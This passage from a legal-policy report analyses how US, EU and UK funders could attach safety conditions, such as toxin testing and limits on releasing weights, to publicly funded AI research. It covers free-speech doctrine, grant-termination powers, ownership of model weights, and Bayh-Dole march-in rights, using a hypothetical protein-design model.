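A ban on releasing software raises the same First Amendment issue only if releasing it counts as speech. The main cases arose from US export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the government required a licence. A federal district court held in 1996 that his source code, the form programmers write and read, was protected speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999 but did not extend the protection to object code, the form a machine runs. The panel's decision is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules.

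Two other appeals courts held that code can be speech but allowed the government to regulate what it does. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit protected source code as a way of exchanging ideas about programming, but allowed courts to consider its function when they weigh the government's reasons for a restriction. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit found that code can be both expressive and functional. It still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

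Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, but nobody discusses a model's billions of weights one by one. On this view, weights resemble object code because they instruct a machine. Their conclusion is a prediction, and they call First Amendment protection for AI development an open legal question.

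There are reasons to doubt it. The Second Circuit remarked in Corley that a novel written entirely in object code would have the same protection as one in English, so something in a format that only machines can easily read can still be protected. Scientists who study the inner workings of models might also argue that they publish weights to communicate with one another. Even if a court accepted that argument, the danger of the toxin model would come from running it, and under Junger and Corley that function would count in favour of a restriction.

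### Three AI terms

A duty to test a funded model is the legally safest of the three terms. The test is part of the work that the government pays for, and a private report to the agency does not require anyone to profess a belief. The university could still publish its disagreement with the test. The term would become legally doubtful if it required the university to announce that protein-design models are dangerous, or if the agency used it to control research that others had funded.

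A duty to withhold weights is probably lawful if it covers only the model that the grant produced. The First Amendment is no obstacle if weights are not speech, and even if they are, the agency can still argue that it chose to buy a model for controlled use, much as it might buy a dataset containing confidential medical records. Greene's concern about separating project knowledge from earlier knowledge is weaker here because a set of weights is a file, and the university can use a log to trace it to the project that produced it. The university could still describe its methods and release other models. It is less clear whether an altered version that researchers later train with private money counts as the grant's product.

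Requiring researchers to submit papers for review carries the most legal risk, and the risk depends on what the reviewer may do. Under the Department of Energy's Bridge Agreement, an objection can delay a paper but not stop it. If an agency official could block any paper that "could enable harm", the term would have much the same defects as the Stanford clause. The agency would have a better case if it limited the veto to listed details, such as the amino acid sequences of working toxins, gave the decision to qualified scientists, and set a short deadline. Even then, a university could call the veto a prior restraint. For research that receives no public money, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow such a restraint only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

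### New powers to end grants

Existing federal rules let an agency terminate a grant, to the extent permitted by law, if the grant no longer serves "the program goals or agency priorities". The second Trump administration often cited this provision when it cancelled billions of dollars in grants. *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Education Department cancelled more than $2 billion in grants in 2025 alone and that courts often objected.

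In August 2025, *EO 14332-Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Trump, 2025) ordered senior officials to review all discretionary grants. It also told agencies to include a "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government end an agreement even if the recipient has not breached it. In *Grant Slam* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring interpreted this requirement as, in effect, an admission that most existing agreements gave the administration no such power.

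On 29 May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) proposed to put the order into the government-wide grant rules. Under the proposal, an agency could end an award whenever it decided that doing so was in its interest. The agency would judge the award by its priorities "as they exist at the time of the termination", according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. Nonprofit Brief's *OMB Grant Rule Freeze Signed Into Law* (2026) notes that the proposal would also narrow recipients' rights to appeal.

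The rule would make it much easier to add safety conditions after a grant is awarded. An agency still could not rewrite an agreement on its own, but it could tell a university to accept a new toxin test or lose the grant. The next administration could use the same power to drop the test, or to cancel a project because it studied AI risks. A condition that lasts only until an agency's priorities change gives little protection against a model that may be used for years.

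Another change could matter more for AI. The Congressional Research Service explains that future amendments by the budget office would apply automatically to all the agencies that joined the rulemaking. These 41 agencies include the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. After public notice and comment, one amendment could then put the same safety term into grants across most of the government, if the office's authority over financial management extends that far.

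Congress has delayed the rule until 11 December 2026 with a stopgap funding bill. *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 370 to 48 in September, by which time the budget office had reviewed almost 165,000 comments. The office's director has said that the rule will not take effect before 1 January. The campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* warns that none of the proposed funding bills would renew the block. The National Science Foundation has separately proposed similar termination terms for its own grants.

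### The court cases over cancelled grants

Recipients who challenge a cancellation first have to find the right court. In two emergency rulings in 2025, on teacher-training grants and National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants, the Supreme Court indicated that claims for the money probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court hears contract claims against the government and mostly awards money, so a university might win compensation years after its laboratory had closed. In the NIH case, however, the Supreme Court left in place a lower court's ruling against the policy behind the cancellations.

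An appeals court drew a similar distinction in August 2026. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that the court barred agencies from freezing grants en masse but held that they could not be forced to pay out the grants. A university could therefore probably ask an ordinary federal court to strike down an unlawful safety policy, but it might have to go elsewhere to recover lost funding.

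The Harvard case concerns the government's motive. The Trump administration cut off Harvard's research funding after the university rejected demands to change its governance and policies. In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs found that the cuts were illegal retaliation and restored more than $2.6 billion (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*). The government had cited antisemitism on campus, but Burroughs saw little connection between that problem and the research. The Commerce Department separately opened an action over Harvard's federally funded patents.

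The First Circuit heard the government's appeal on 5 October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer as saying that "there's no First Amendment right to money" and that the dispute was contractual and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The judges seemed doubtful, as Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* also reports. Nobody has a constitutional right to a grant, but the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions forbids the government to withdraw one as punishment for protected speech.

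An agency defending a safety condition should therefore be able to connect it to a risk in the funded work. A toxin test is clearly relevant to a model that designs proteins. The same test would look like a pretext if the agency imposed it on a history department, or only on universities that had criticised the government.

### The EU and the UK

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, also sets conditions through grant agreements. The European Commission or one of its agencies signs each agreement with the recipients, based on a standard model that includes duties on ethics and security. The funder can reduce or end the grant after a serious breach. EU law governs the agreement, supplemented by Belgian law where necessary, and disputes go to the EU's courts.

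The UK's main public research funder is UK Research and Innovation, created under the Higher Education and Research Act 2017. It attaches standard terms to its awards, and a university accepts them when it takes the money. The Act requires ministers to have regard to the principle that researchers are best placed to judge individual proposals, which makes it harder for a minister to impose a safety term on one disfavoured project.

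The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and scientific research, and the UK's Human Rights Act 1998 protects freedom of expression. Neither depends on the American distinction between the funded programme and the recipient's other speech. A European or British court would be more likely to ask whether a restriction on publishing was proportionate to the danger, so a narrow delay for a toxin paper would have a good chance of being upheld, while an open-ended veto would not.

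## Which results a condition reaches: patents, code, data and model weights

A lawful condition can still fail to cover the result that could do harm. In the hypothetical case, that result is mainly the weights of the protein-design model. US research rules treat inventions, copyrighted works and data separately, and the standard rules do not mention model weights.

### What counts as a subject invention

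The Bayh-Dole Act applies only to subject inventions. The patent clause in the Department of Energy's templates repeats the statutory definition, which covers any invention of the recipient "conceived or first actually reduced to practice in the performance of work under" the agreement. Conceiving an invention means forming a complete idea of it, and actually reducing it to practice means making it work. Either is enough, so a training method that a researcher thought of before the grant but first got to work with grant money is a subject invention.

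Under the Act, an "invention" must be something that is or may be patentable, something that the patent title of the US Code protects in another way, or a new plant variety. Copyright and trade secret law are in other parts of the code, so a result that only those laws protect is not an invention.

Model weights usually can't be patented. Patent law covers processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, and weights are a long list of numbers. In Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging (2014), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that data without a physical form fits none of these categories. A university could try to patent a method of designing proteins with a model, but the invention would then be the method, not the weights. That patent might also fail, because in Recentive v. Fox (2025) the same court rejected patents that merely applied generic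 machine learning to a new kind of data.

The patent on the training method ordinarily does not cover running the finished weights, because running a model does not involve training it. A safety condition on subject inventions could therefore bind every company that licensed the method and still leave the start-up free to do what it liked with the weights.

### Stanford v. Roche

The Act also requires the invention to be one "of the contractor", meaning the recipient of the money. That phrase was central to the Supreme Court's decision in *Stanford v. Roche* (2011).

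Around 1988 Mark Holodniy joined Stanford as a research fellow and signed a form agreeing to assign his inventions to the university. He then spent nine months at a company called Cetus to learn a technique for copying DNA. Before giving him access, Cetus had him sign an agreement that he "will assign and do[es] hereby assign" to the company whatever he invented as a consequence of that access. While there, he and Cetus employees devised a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. He and other Stanford employees later tested the method, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for some of the related research, and Stanford obtained three patents. Roche bought Cetus's rights in 1991 and sold test kits based on the method, and Stanford sued Roche in 2005.

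The Federal Circuit held that the inventor only promised a future transfer of rights in the Stanford form, while the Cetus form transferred them immediately. Roche therefore had an ownership interest, and Stanford could not sue it for infringement. The Supreme Court considered only Stanford's argument that the Bayh-Dole Act had overridden the inventor's rights because the research was federally funded, and did not review the Federal Circuit's reading of the two forms.

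The Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. Under patent law since 1790, an invention initially belongs to its inventor, and employing the inventor is not enough to transfer ownership. The Act allows a recipient to "retain" title, which implies that the recipient already has it. Stanford's reading would have allowed a university to acquire an employee's invention because a single federal dollar went into it. The Court thought Congress would have stated such a large change clearly, as it had in some other funding statutes.

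The Court expected little disruption, because universities generally obtain written assignments from their staff. Since 2018 the government's standard patent clause has required these assignments. The corresponding term in the Department of Energy's simplified patent appendix requires a written agreement from employees to disclose inventions, but does not mention assignment.

The problem could easily recur in AI research, where many people divide their time between a university and a company. If a doctoral student on the protein project had already signed over future inventions to an AI firm, the firm might own a share of the training method, and a condition limited to subject inventions would not cover that share. The agency could avoid the problem by requiring signed assignments before releasing any money.

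### Inventions made with AI

A patent also requires a human inventor. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or a research database. Examiners should reject claims in any application that names an AI system as an inventor. The person named must have conceived the invention, which requires a specific, settled idea of the solution, not just a general goal or research plan.

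The guidance replaced a 2024 version that used a test meant for joint inventors, which requires each person to have made a significant contribution. The patent office now uses that test only to compare people's contributions. If one person worked with an AI system, the office considers only whether that person conceived the invention.

Suppose a researcher asks the protein model for a molecule that binds to a certain virus, and the model proposes a sequence that works. The researcher began with only a goal, and it is debatable whether reading the model's answer counts as conceiving the molecule. The guidance accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas" and remain tools, which favours the researcher, but its definition of conception weighs against the researcher.

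If no human conceived the molecule, it cannot be patented and is not a subject invention, so the government gets no rights in it under the Bayh-Dole Act. This may seldom matter for now, because the patent office presumes that the people named in an application are the true inventors. It could matter more as AI systems do more of the work, particularly if a company would rather keep a molecule secret than patent it.

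### Copyright and data under a grant

For results other than inventions, US grants generally follow section 200.315 of the government-wide rules, *Intangible property*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR). The recipient owns what it produces and may claim copyright in it. The agency keeps a permanent, nonexclusive, royalty-free licence to copy, publish and use the work for federal purposes, and it may let others do the same. In the invented case, these rights would cover the paper and the code.

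The government may also "obtain", use and publish data produced under the award. The right to obtain data may be its most useful right for safety, because if weights count as data, the agency could demand a copy and run its own toxin test. But the section does not define data for this purpose. It defines only "research data", which a recipient must sometimes supply for freedom-of-information requests, and that definition excludes trade secrets. An agency that wants access to weights would do better to name them in the grant.

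One sentence in the section does require the recipient to use intangible property acquired under the award for the originally authorised purpose, and not to encumber it without approval. An agency could argue that designing toxins was never an authorised purpose. However, the sentence sets no safety standard, and the university could reply that a research grant normally authorises it to share its results. The Federal Register (2026) explanation of the pending rewrite of the grant rules describes no change to the section.

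### Data clauses in procurement contracts

In procurement contracts, the general clause for civilian agencies usually gives the government unlimited rights in data, including software, that the contractor first produces under the contract. The government can use, disclose, copy and adapt this material for any purpose, and allow others to do so. The contractor can usually withhold confidential data that it developed at private expense.

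Under the Defense Department's clauses, the government's rights depend more on who paid for the development. If the government paid for all of it, its rights are unlimited. If both sides paid, it may use the results only for government purposes, normally for five years, and then its rights become unlimited. If the contractor paid for everything, the government's rights are much narrower. A company that fine-tunes its own model under a defence contract would therefore have reason to record whose money paid for each version.

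The general civilian clause leaves contractors free to use and publish what they produce, unless the contract or laws on exports and national security provide otherwise. A separate clause for "special works", such as films or official histories made for the government, bars the contractor from using, releasing or publishing the data without the contracting officer's written permission.

If the agency put the special works clause in a contract for an AI model, it could probably control the release of the weights directly. But the clause is for procurement contracts, which pay for much less AI research than grants do. A university could also object to a general ban on publication on the grounds that succeeded in the artificial heart case.

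### A right to use is not a power to restrict

Apart from the special works clause, these rules mostly give the government a nonexclusive licence, which lets it use the results but not restrict anyone else's use. If the start-up sold a careless customer access to the protein model, the agency could run the model in its own laboratory but could not stop the sale. To stop it, the agency would need to own the rights that the start-up relied on, hold an enforceable promise from the start-up or the university, or use a law that applied to the start-up regardless of funding.

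Some of the government's rights could make a dangerous result easier to obtain. The grant rules let an agency require recipients to put copyrighted works in a public repository. The Department of Energy's standard patent appendix extends the government's patent licence to the American Science Cloud and to the "development and dissemination of AI models".

The department's proprietary data appendix protects data from the model milestone for a negotiated number of years, after which the government has unlimited rights in it. The department may also remove the protective marking early if the recipient breaks the term on foreign access. The threat of losing a trade secret is a useful deterrent, but it would be strange to carry it out because a recipient mishandled a toxin model, since that would remove a barrier to wider disclosure. The department would still not have to publish the weights,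 and would have good reason not to.

In both data appendices, the government's unlimited rights apply to data that the recipient delivers, so they may not cover weights that stay on the university's server. The Bridge Agreement goes further when a national laboratory takes part. It gives the government unlimited rights in all information generated under the agreement unless a party has marked it as protected.

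### Copyright, trade secrets and contracts for weights

It is legally unclear whether anyone can own copyright in model weights. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025). Developers design the model and choose its training data, but a program sets the individual weights. The expense of training is not enough to earn copyright, because the Supreme Court held in Feist v. Rural Telephone (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that effort without creativity does not qualify.

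The argument that copyright covers model weights relies on the legal definition of a computer program, which includes instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to produce a result. A developer could claim that weights are part of such a program and that its own creative choices shaped them. EU law also has a database right, which is based on investment instead of creativity. That right fits weights poorly because it protects collections of independent items, and a single weight means almost nothing without the others.

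The open version of the Bridge Agreement requires the parties to "assert Copyright" in the model weights and release them under an open-source licence. However, the parties cannot create copyright by agreement. If copyright does not cover the weights, a third party who copies them does not infringe it, and the licence's conditions bind that person only if contract law makes them binding.

Trade secret law fits unpublished weights better. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The university could sue someone who stole the weights, or a company that bought them knowing the seller had broken a duty of confidence. But it would have no claim against someone who independently trained a similar model, and the protection ends once the weights are public.

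A contract can cover model weights whether or not a property right protects them, but it generally binds only its parties, so each new contract has to repeat the duty to test altered versions. A funder can avoid much of the uncertainty by naming weights in the condition, as the department's definition of AI artifacts does, and adding a flow-down clause, which requires recipients to include the duty in later contracts. The condition then depends on the recipient's promise, not on a property right that a court may later deny.

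### Conditions attached to data

A public body can also attach conditions to an input the project needs. The conditions then apply because the model was made with that input, regardless of who funded the research, and nobody has to decide what kind of property the result is.

NIH already attaches conditions to human genomic data, which it keeps in controlled-access repositories. Researchers who want the data must sign an agreement not to share it, or anything derived from it, with unapproved people. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies generative models trained on the data, including their parameters, as data derivatives. Approved users may continue to develop such models if NIH has approved that use, but may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must not keep the models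 after the project closes, but they can apply to renew the project.

The rule is a safety condition meant to protect the privacy of the people who supplied the data, rather than potential victims of the model's misuse. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone with a copy might be able to extract them. The rule is firmer than the Department of Energy's red-team term because nobody has to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. For the same reason, it also stops researchers from sharing models that reveal nothing about anyone. NIH described the restrictions as a temporary pause and asked the public how researchers might retain and share models safely.

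In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed revisions to its genomic data policy. They included no specific rule for generative models, but one proposal could be useful for them. An imputation server fills in missing parts of a person's genetic data by comparing it with a reference panel, and users receive the results but not the panel. NIH asked for comments on letting approved users run such servers if they protect the underlying data from attack and a federal agency funds or operates the server. The university could similarly answer requests to its protein-design model without releasing the weights.

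NIH can cut off a researcher who breaks the agreement, but it would struggle to confirm that someone had deleted every copy of a model. The approach also depends on controlling data that developers cannot easily get elsewhere. Protein-design models are trained largely on public databases, so in the invented case there might be no data agreement in which to require the toxin test.

### Conditions attached to public computing

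A safety condition could also apply to computing time. The operator of a supercomputer knows who holds each account and can suspend it, whatever the legal status of the files the user produces.

The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. It gives researchers access to computing, data and models from government agencies and companies. One part supports open research. Another, led by NIH and the Department of Energy, supports work that needs stronger privacy and security. The organisations that supply the resources set their own terms of use, so a project's duties can depend on which resources it receives.

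EuroHPC, the partnership through which the European Union and participating countries buy and run supercomputers, awards much of its research time through competitive calls. The calls have generally focused on civilian work and required users to report on their results. Under the Genesis Mission's Bridge Agreement, work with a national laboratory is subject to the laboratory's access restrictions, including those on foreign nationals and foreign ownership.

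Terms like these mainly control who may use a facility and for what purpose. A term modelled on NIH's rule could also cover the weights users train there. For example, the operator might hold the weights until the university submits its toxin test. This would be easier to enforce than a duty to delete the weights later, because the operator would still have the only copy. But a team could avoid the term by renting commercial computers if its model were small enough to train within its budget.

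### The invented case, result by result

The table shows how each set of rules applies to the five results of the protein project, assuming the university has a valid assignment of the training method. The procurement column shows what would have happened if the agency had used a contract with the general civilian clause.

| Result | Bayh-Dole Act | Grant rule (section 200.315) | General procurement data clause | Condition on data or computing |
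|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Does not apply | Government may copy and publish it for federal purposes | Government may copy and distribute it | Applies only if the terms mention publications |
| Patented training method | Applies; government may use the method | Leaves patents to the patent rules | Leaves patents to a separate clause | Applies only if the terms mention inventions |
| Code | Does not apply to the code itself | Government may use it for federal purposes | Government usually has unlimited rights | Applies if the terms mention code |
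| Data the team collected | Does not apply | Government may obtain, use and publish it | Government usually has unlimited rights | Applies if the terms mention new data |
| Weights | Usually does not apply | Government may use them if they count as data or a copyrighted work | Government probably has unlimited rights | Applies if the terms mention models or parameters, as NIH's do |

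## March-in rights and the other powers of the Bayh-Dole Act

In the invented case, the Bayh-Dole Act covers the patented training method and little else. The Act mainly settles who owns an invention and encourages the owner to put it to use, but it also leaves the government several powers over the owner. The best known is the march-in right, which lets the government make the owner license the invention to others, but some of the lesser-known powers are more useful for safety.

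### The bargain of 1980

Before 1980 the government generally kept the rights to inventions it funded. *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds* (Palmer, 2026) cites a GAO figure that agencies had licensed fewer than 5 per cent of their 28,000 patents. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg later pointed out that this figure exaggerates the failure of the old system, because many of the patents covered defence inventions that contractors could have kept but did not want.

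The Act lets universities, other non-profit organisations and small businesses keep title to their inventions. The U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights* section lists their obligations. They must tell the funding agency about each invention, decide within two years whether to keep title, apply for a patent, and report on how they are using the invention if the agency asks. The government receives a permanent free licence for its own purposes. Non-profits must also share royalties with the inventor and spend the rest on research or education.

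Recipients do not always want title to their inventions. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026) found that they kept title to about 56 per cent of the inventions they disclosed in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and declined it for 21 per cent, mostly because they saw little commercial potential. They could easily decline title to a technique that makes AI models safer but earns no money. The agency could then take title and let everyone use the technique without marching in.

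The Act's definition of a funding agreement covers contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. The Department of Energy (2021) notes that the Act does not apply to one kind of agreement it makes under its other transaction authority. If a Genesis Mission project uses an other transaction, the government's powers over inventions would therefore have to come from the agreement's patent appendix.

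### How a march-in works

The U.S. Code's *March-in rights* section lets the agency that funded an invention march in on any of four grounds:

1. The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, or is not expected to take them within a reasonable time.
2. A march-in is necessary to "alleviate health or safety needs" that the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy.
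3. A march-in is necessary to meet requirements for public use in federal regulations, which the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy.
4. The owner or an exclusive licensee has not complied with the Act's terms on manufacturing in the United States.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of march-in rights* sets out the procedure. The agency first writes to the owner and asks for an informal consultation, where the two sides may find another solution. Within 120 days of the consultation, the agency must start formal proceedings or drop the matter. To start them, it sends a second notice that gives its reasons and names the fields of use in which it might require a licence.

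The owner then has 30 days to object. If the objection raises a genuine dispute about the facts, an official investigates, and the owner can bring a lawyer, present witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. Both sides then have 30 days to comment on the findings. The agency head must decide within 90 days of the fact-finding or any oral argument, whichever is later. If the agency head misses that deadline, the proceeding ends and the agency can never march in on the same facts and reasons.

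An owner that loses has 60 days to petition the Court of Federal Claims. The statute suspends the agency's decision during an appeal only for the first and third grounds, so under the statute alone a march-in for health or safety could take effect at once. But the regulation suspends every decision that goes against the owner. NIST, which writes the regulation, could presumably change it to let health or safety march-ins take effect immediately, without a new law.

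If the decision stands, the owner must license the invention to a "responsible applicant" on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the agency grants the licence itself. The licence may be exclusive or nonexclusive.

### Whether "health or safety needs" cover harm from a technology

Using march-in rights against a dangerous AI system would be justified only if the second ground covers harm from a technology as well as lack of access to it, and a compulsory licence would reduce that harm.

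The wording leaves some room for the first premise, since people need protection from toxins just as patients need drugs. One of the Act's stated objectives is to protect the public against "nonuse or unreasonable use of inventions", and the agency must consider the Act's objectives when it decides on a contested march-in. Selling a toxin-design service to anyone who pays could well be an unreasonable use.

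However, the second ground applies when the owner and its licensees fail to satisfy a need, and owners normally satisfy needs by supplying something. NIST interpreted the ground this way in draft guidance published in December 2023. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) describes the guidance's examples, which were a water purification technology and respiratory masks, both in public health emergencies. No court has interpreted the provision, because no agency has used it. An agency that relied on the broader reading would have no precedent and face a serious textual objection.

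### What a compulsory licence can do

The second premise usually fails even if the first is true, because a march-in only adds a licensee. If the start-up sold its protein-design service to careless customers, the agency could license the training method to a competitor, but there would be two services. The agency could put safety duties in the competitor's licence, but the start-up's licence would stay the same.

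In theory, an agency could try to get around this by giving a cautious firm an exclusive licence to use the training method for protein design. That firm could then try to stop the start-up. This would be an odd way to apply a law meant to get inventions used, and it is unclear whether a court would let the new licence displace an existing one. It would also do little good, because the start-up already has the weights and can run them without the training method.

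A march-in makes more sense when the invention is itself a safeguard. Suppose a university uses grant money to invent a reliable way to stop protein models from designing toxins, and gives one company an exclusive licence. The company uses the safeguard in its own product but refuses to share it with competitors, so their models remain more dangerous than they need to be. The agency could rely on the ordinary meaning of the second ground, because public safety depends on access to the invention and wider use would reduce the harm. If the company had shelved the safeguard, the first ground would apply too.

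The third ground for march-in could help if a federal regulation required every protein-design service to use the safeguard. Under NIST's draft, the agency could then ask whether the owner had made the safeguard available to everyone who needed it.

The licence would cover only the patented method, so the company could still withhold its code, test data and other patents. An agency can require a recipient to license inventions that did not come from the funded work only if the funding agreement includes that term and the head of the agency has approved it and signed a written justification. Competitors might therefore have the right to use the safeguard but still need months to build a working version.

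### Why agencies refused the main petitions

Anyone can ask an agency to march in. Agencies refused all of the roughly dozen such petitions that GAO counts since 1980, most of which were about the price of a drug or other medical technology.

In 1997 CellPro, which sold a device for separating stem cells, asked NIH to march in on Johns Hopkins University's patents. CellPro had lost an infringement suit over the patents and argued that patients would lose access to its device. NIH refused because Baxter, which held a licence, was working to bring its own device to market, and because a court order kept CellPro's device available in the meantime.

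In 2004 a non-profit organisation petitioned over Norvir, an HIV drug, after Abbott Laboratories raised its US price by about 400 per cent. NIH answered that patients could already get the drug, and that drug pricing was a matter for Congress.

The Fabrazyme petition of 2010 involved a real shortage. Genzyme was rationing this treatment for Fabry disease, a rare inherited illness, after contamination at its factory. NIH still refused to march in, because no other manufacturer could have won approval for its own version soon enough to help.

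Several petitions between 2016 and 2021 concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost $178,000 a year without insurance. The health department refused the last of them in March 2023. It said that the drug was widely available and that a march-in would take too long to lower the price before the patents expired.

These refusals are discouraging for anyone who wants to use march-in rights against a dangerous product. In the Norvir and Xtandi cases, the agencies declined to act partly because people could buy the drug, and people could buy a dangerous AI service too. March-in rights have somewhat better prospects as a way to obtain a withheld safeguard. NIH's reason for refusing the Fabrazyme petition would have less force there, since a software company could adopt a safeguard without going through drug approval.

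In December 2023, NIST published draft guidance intended to make march-ins easier by letting agencies consider a product's price under the first two grounds. Of the 51,762 comments that took a position, about 91 per cent supported the draft, but all 52 from universities opposed it. As of December 2025, NIST had not finished the guidance and had no timeline for finishing it, because the agencies could not agree.

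The guidance might have affected few drugs anyway. GAO cites a study of 883 drugs approved between 1985 and 2022, which estimated that only 18 had all their patents subject to the Act. A company that wants to copy any of the others needs a license to patents that the government cannot march in on. AI products would pose a similar problem, because they usually combine many techniques with code and weights that no patent covers.

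### The action against Harvard

The Commerce Department's action against Harvard is the closest any agency has come to marching in. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* describes the letter Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to the university's president on 8 August 2025. Lutnick accused Harvard of disclosing inventions late, neglecting the Act's preference for American industry, and failing to put inventions to practical use. He threatened to license Harvard's patents to others and to take title to inventions for which it had missed a deadline. He also told Harvard to send a list of all its patents from federally funded research, with proof that it had complied with the Act.

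The department seems to have skipped the first steps of the procedure. The law firm Tarter Krinsky & Drogin explains in *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* that an agency must try to resolve the matter informally and then state the facts behind its case and the field of use. Lutnick instead declared Harvard in breach and asked it for information that would show whether it was. Lisa Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, told Higher Ed Dive that there was "no articulation of any legal theory". Also, only the agency that funded an invention may march in on it, and much of Harvard's federal research money comes from NIH, which belongs to a different department.

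No result of the action appears to be public. GAO wrote in February 2026 that agencies had never exercised march-in rights, and neither side seems to have announced a licence, a transfer of title or an end to the review since then. *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings* (Moody, 2026) reports that Harvard's wider dispute with the government, which also concerns international enrolment, is still on appeal.

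If the department does act, Harvard could claim that the government has taken its property without compensation. *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, by another law firm, MBHB, considers that claim. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the Constitution's protection against such takings covers patents. If it does, Harvard would have a stronger claim over losing title, which could deprive it of a patent's whole value, than over a compulsory licence. For a licence, a court would consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations, and whether the government had singled the owner out.

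The government's best reply may be that Harvard agreed to these powers when it accepted the money. That reply would be stronger if the government were enforcing a safety condition that had been in the funding agreement from the start and applied to every recipient with a similar project.

### Proposals to take a share of revenue or replace the Act

In September 2025 Lutnick said that taxpayers should receive half the profit from university patents. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reports that NIST, part of the Commerce Department, then issued a call for proposals under which recipients might have to pay royalties or share revenue. But the administration's settlements with Columbia and Brown did not mention patents. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which campaigns to protect the Act, says that lawmakers considered profit-sharing in early versions of the bill but abandoned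 it because agencies concluded that it would deter licensing.

Giving the agency a share of the start-up's revenue would not make any product safer. It might make products less safe, because the agency would then have a financial reason to tolerate risky sales.

Others want to replace the Act. Allen (2026), executive director of the Bayh-Dole Coalition, argues in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* against proposals to manage federally funded research like a government venture fund. In the coalition's *Bayh-Dole Bulletin*, Allen also complains about calls for Washington to take charge of inventions again. A government that owned the inventions could refuse to grant a dangerous licence, which a march-in right does not let it do, but it would need staff who could recognise dangerous licences.

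Paul Dabbar and Ted Garrish, who now hold senior posts in the administration, suggested in 2024 that march-in rights could stop Chinese entities from illegally appropriating federally funded discoveries. But licensing an invention to someone else would not take it away from a company that already had it.

### Exceptional circumstances

The Act's most promising power for safety applies before the award. In "exceptional circumstances", an agency may restrict or remove a recipient's right to keep title to its inventions if it determines that doing so will better promote the Act's objectives. The agency must send the Commerce Department a written analysis within 30 days of the award, and the recipient can appeal. The agency needs this procedure only to change the standard patent rights. It could require tests of model weights without following the procedure, because the Act does not cover weights.

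The Department of Energy made a determination of this kind in June 2021 for all its science and energy programmes, having already made them for narrower fields, such as quantum information science in 2020. The 2021 clause requires recipients to manufacture products substantially in the United States unless they can show that this is not commercially feasible. They may license or transfer an invention only to parties that accept the same terms, and they need approval for a change of control. If a recipient does not comply, the department can take title to the invention. Other parts of the department could join by signing the determination, and an addendum extended it to the agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

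A safety clause could have the same structure, with a toxin test in place of the manufacturing duty. It might also apply to model weights. The department's clause covers products that embody a subject invention and those "produced through the use of any subject invention". The protein model's weights are arguably in the second group, because the university trained them with its patented method. If the start-up altered the weights with the same method, it would have to test the new version too. The penalty for a breach would still be the loss of the patent, so the start-up could keep the weights.

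Safety is a less certain basis for a determination. The Department of Energy could rely on one of the Act's express objectives, the promotion of American industry. A safety determination would depend mostly on the objective of preventing "unreasonable use", which the department also quoted. But the department interpreted "exceptional" broadly. It pointed to decades of lost manufacturing, and argued that it needed a general rule because it could not predict which technologies would matter next. If those circumstances are exceptional, a specific danger from protein-design models should be too.

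The determination was unpopular with technology-transfer managers, who license university inventions. AUTM (2022), an association that represents them, predicted that the new clause would "dramatically inhibit" commercialisation. However, the department allows waivers, and a safety clause could similarly exempt models that pose little risk.

### Losing title for failure to report

An agency can also take title when a recipient fails to report an invention properly. The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *Campbell Plastics Engineering & Mfg., Inc. v. Les Brownlee* (2004). In 1992 Campbell Plastics, a small company, won an Army contract to develop parts of a protective mask for aircrew. The contract required the company to report inventions on a particular form. Over the next few years, it sent the Army many drawings and progress reports about joining parts of the mask by sonic welding,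 but it reported no inventions on the forms it submitted. It applied for a patent on the welded mask in 1997 and notified the Army after receiving the patent in 1999.

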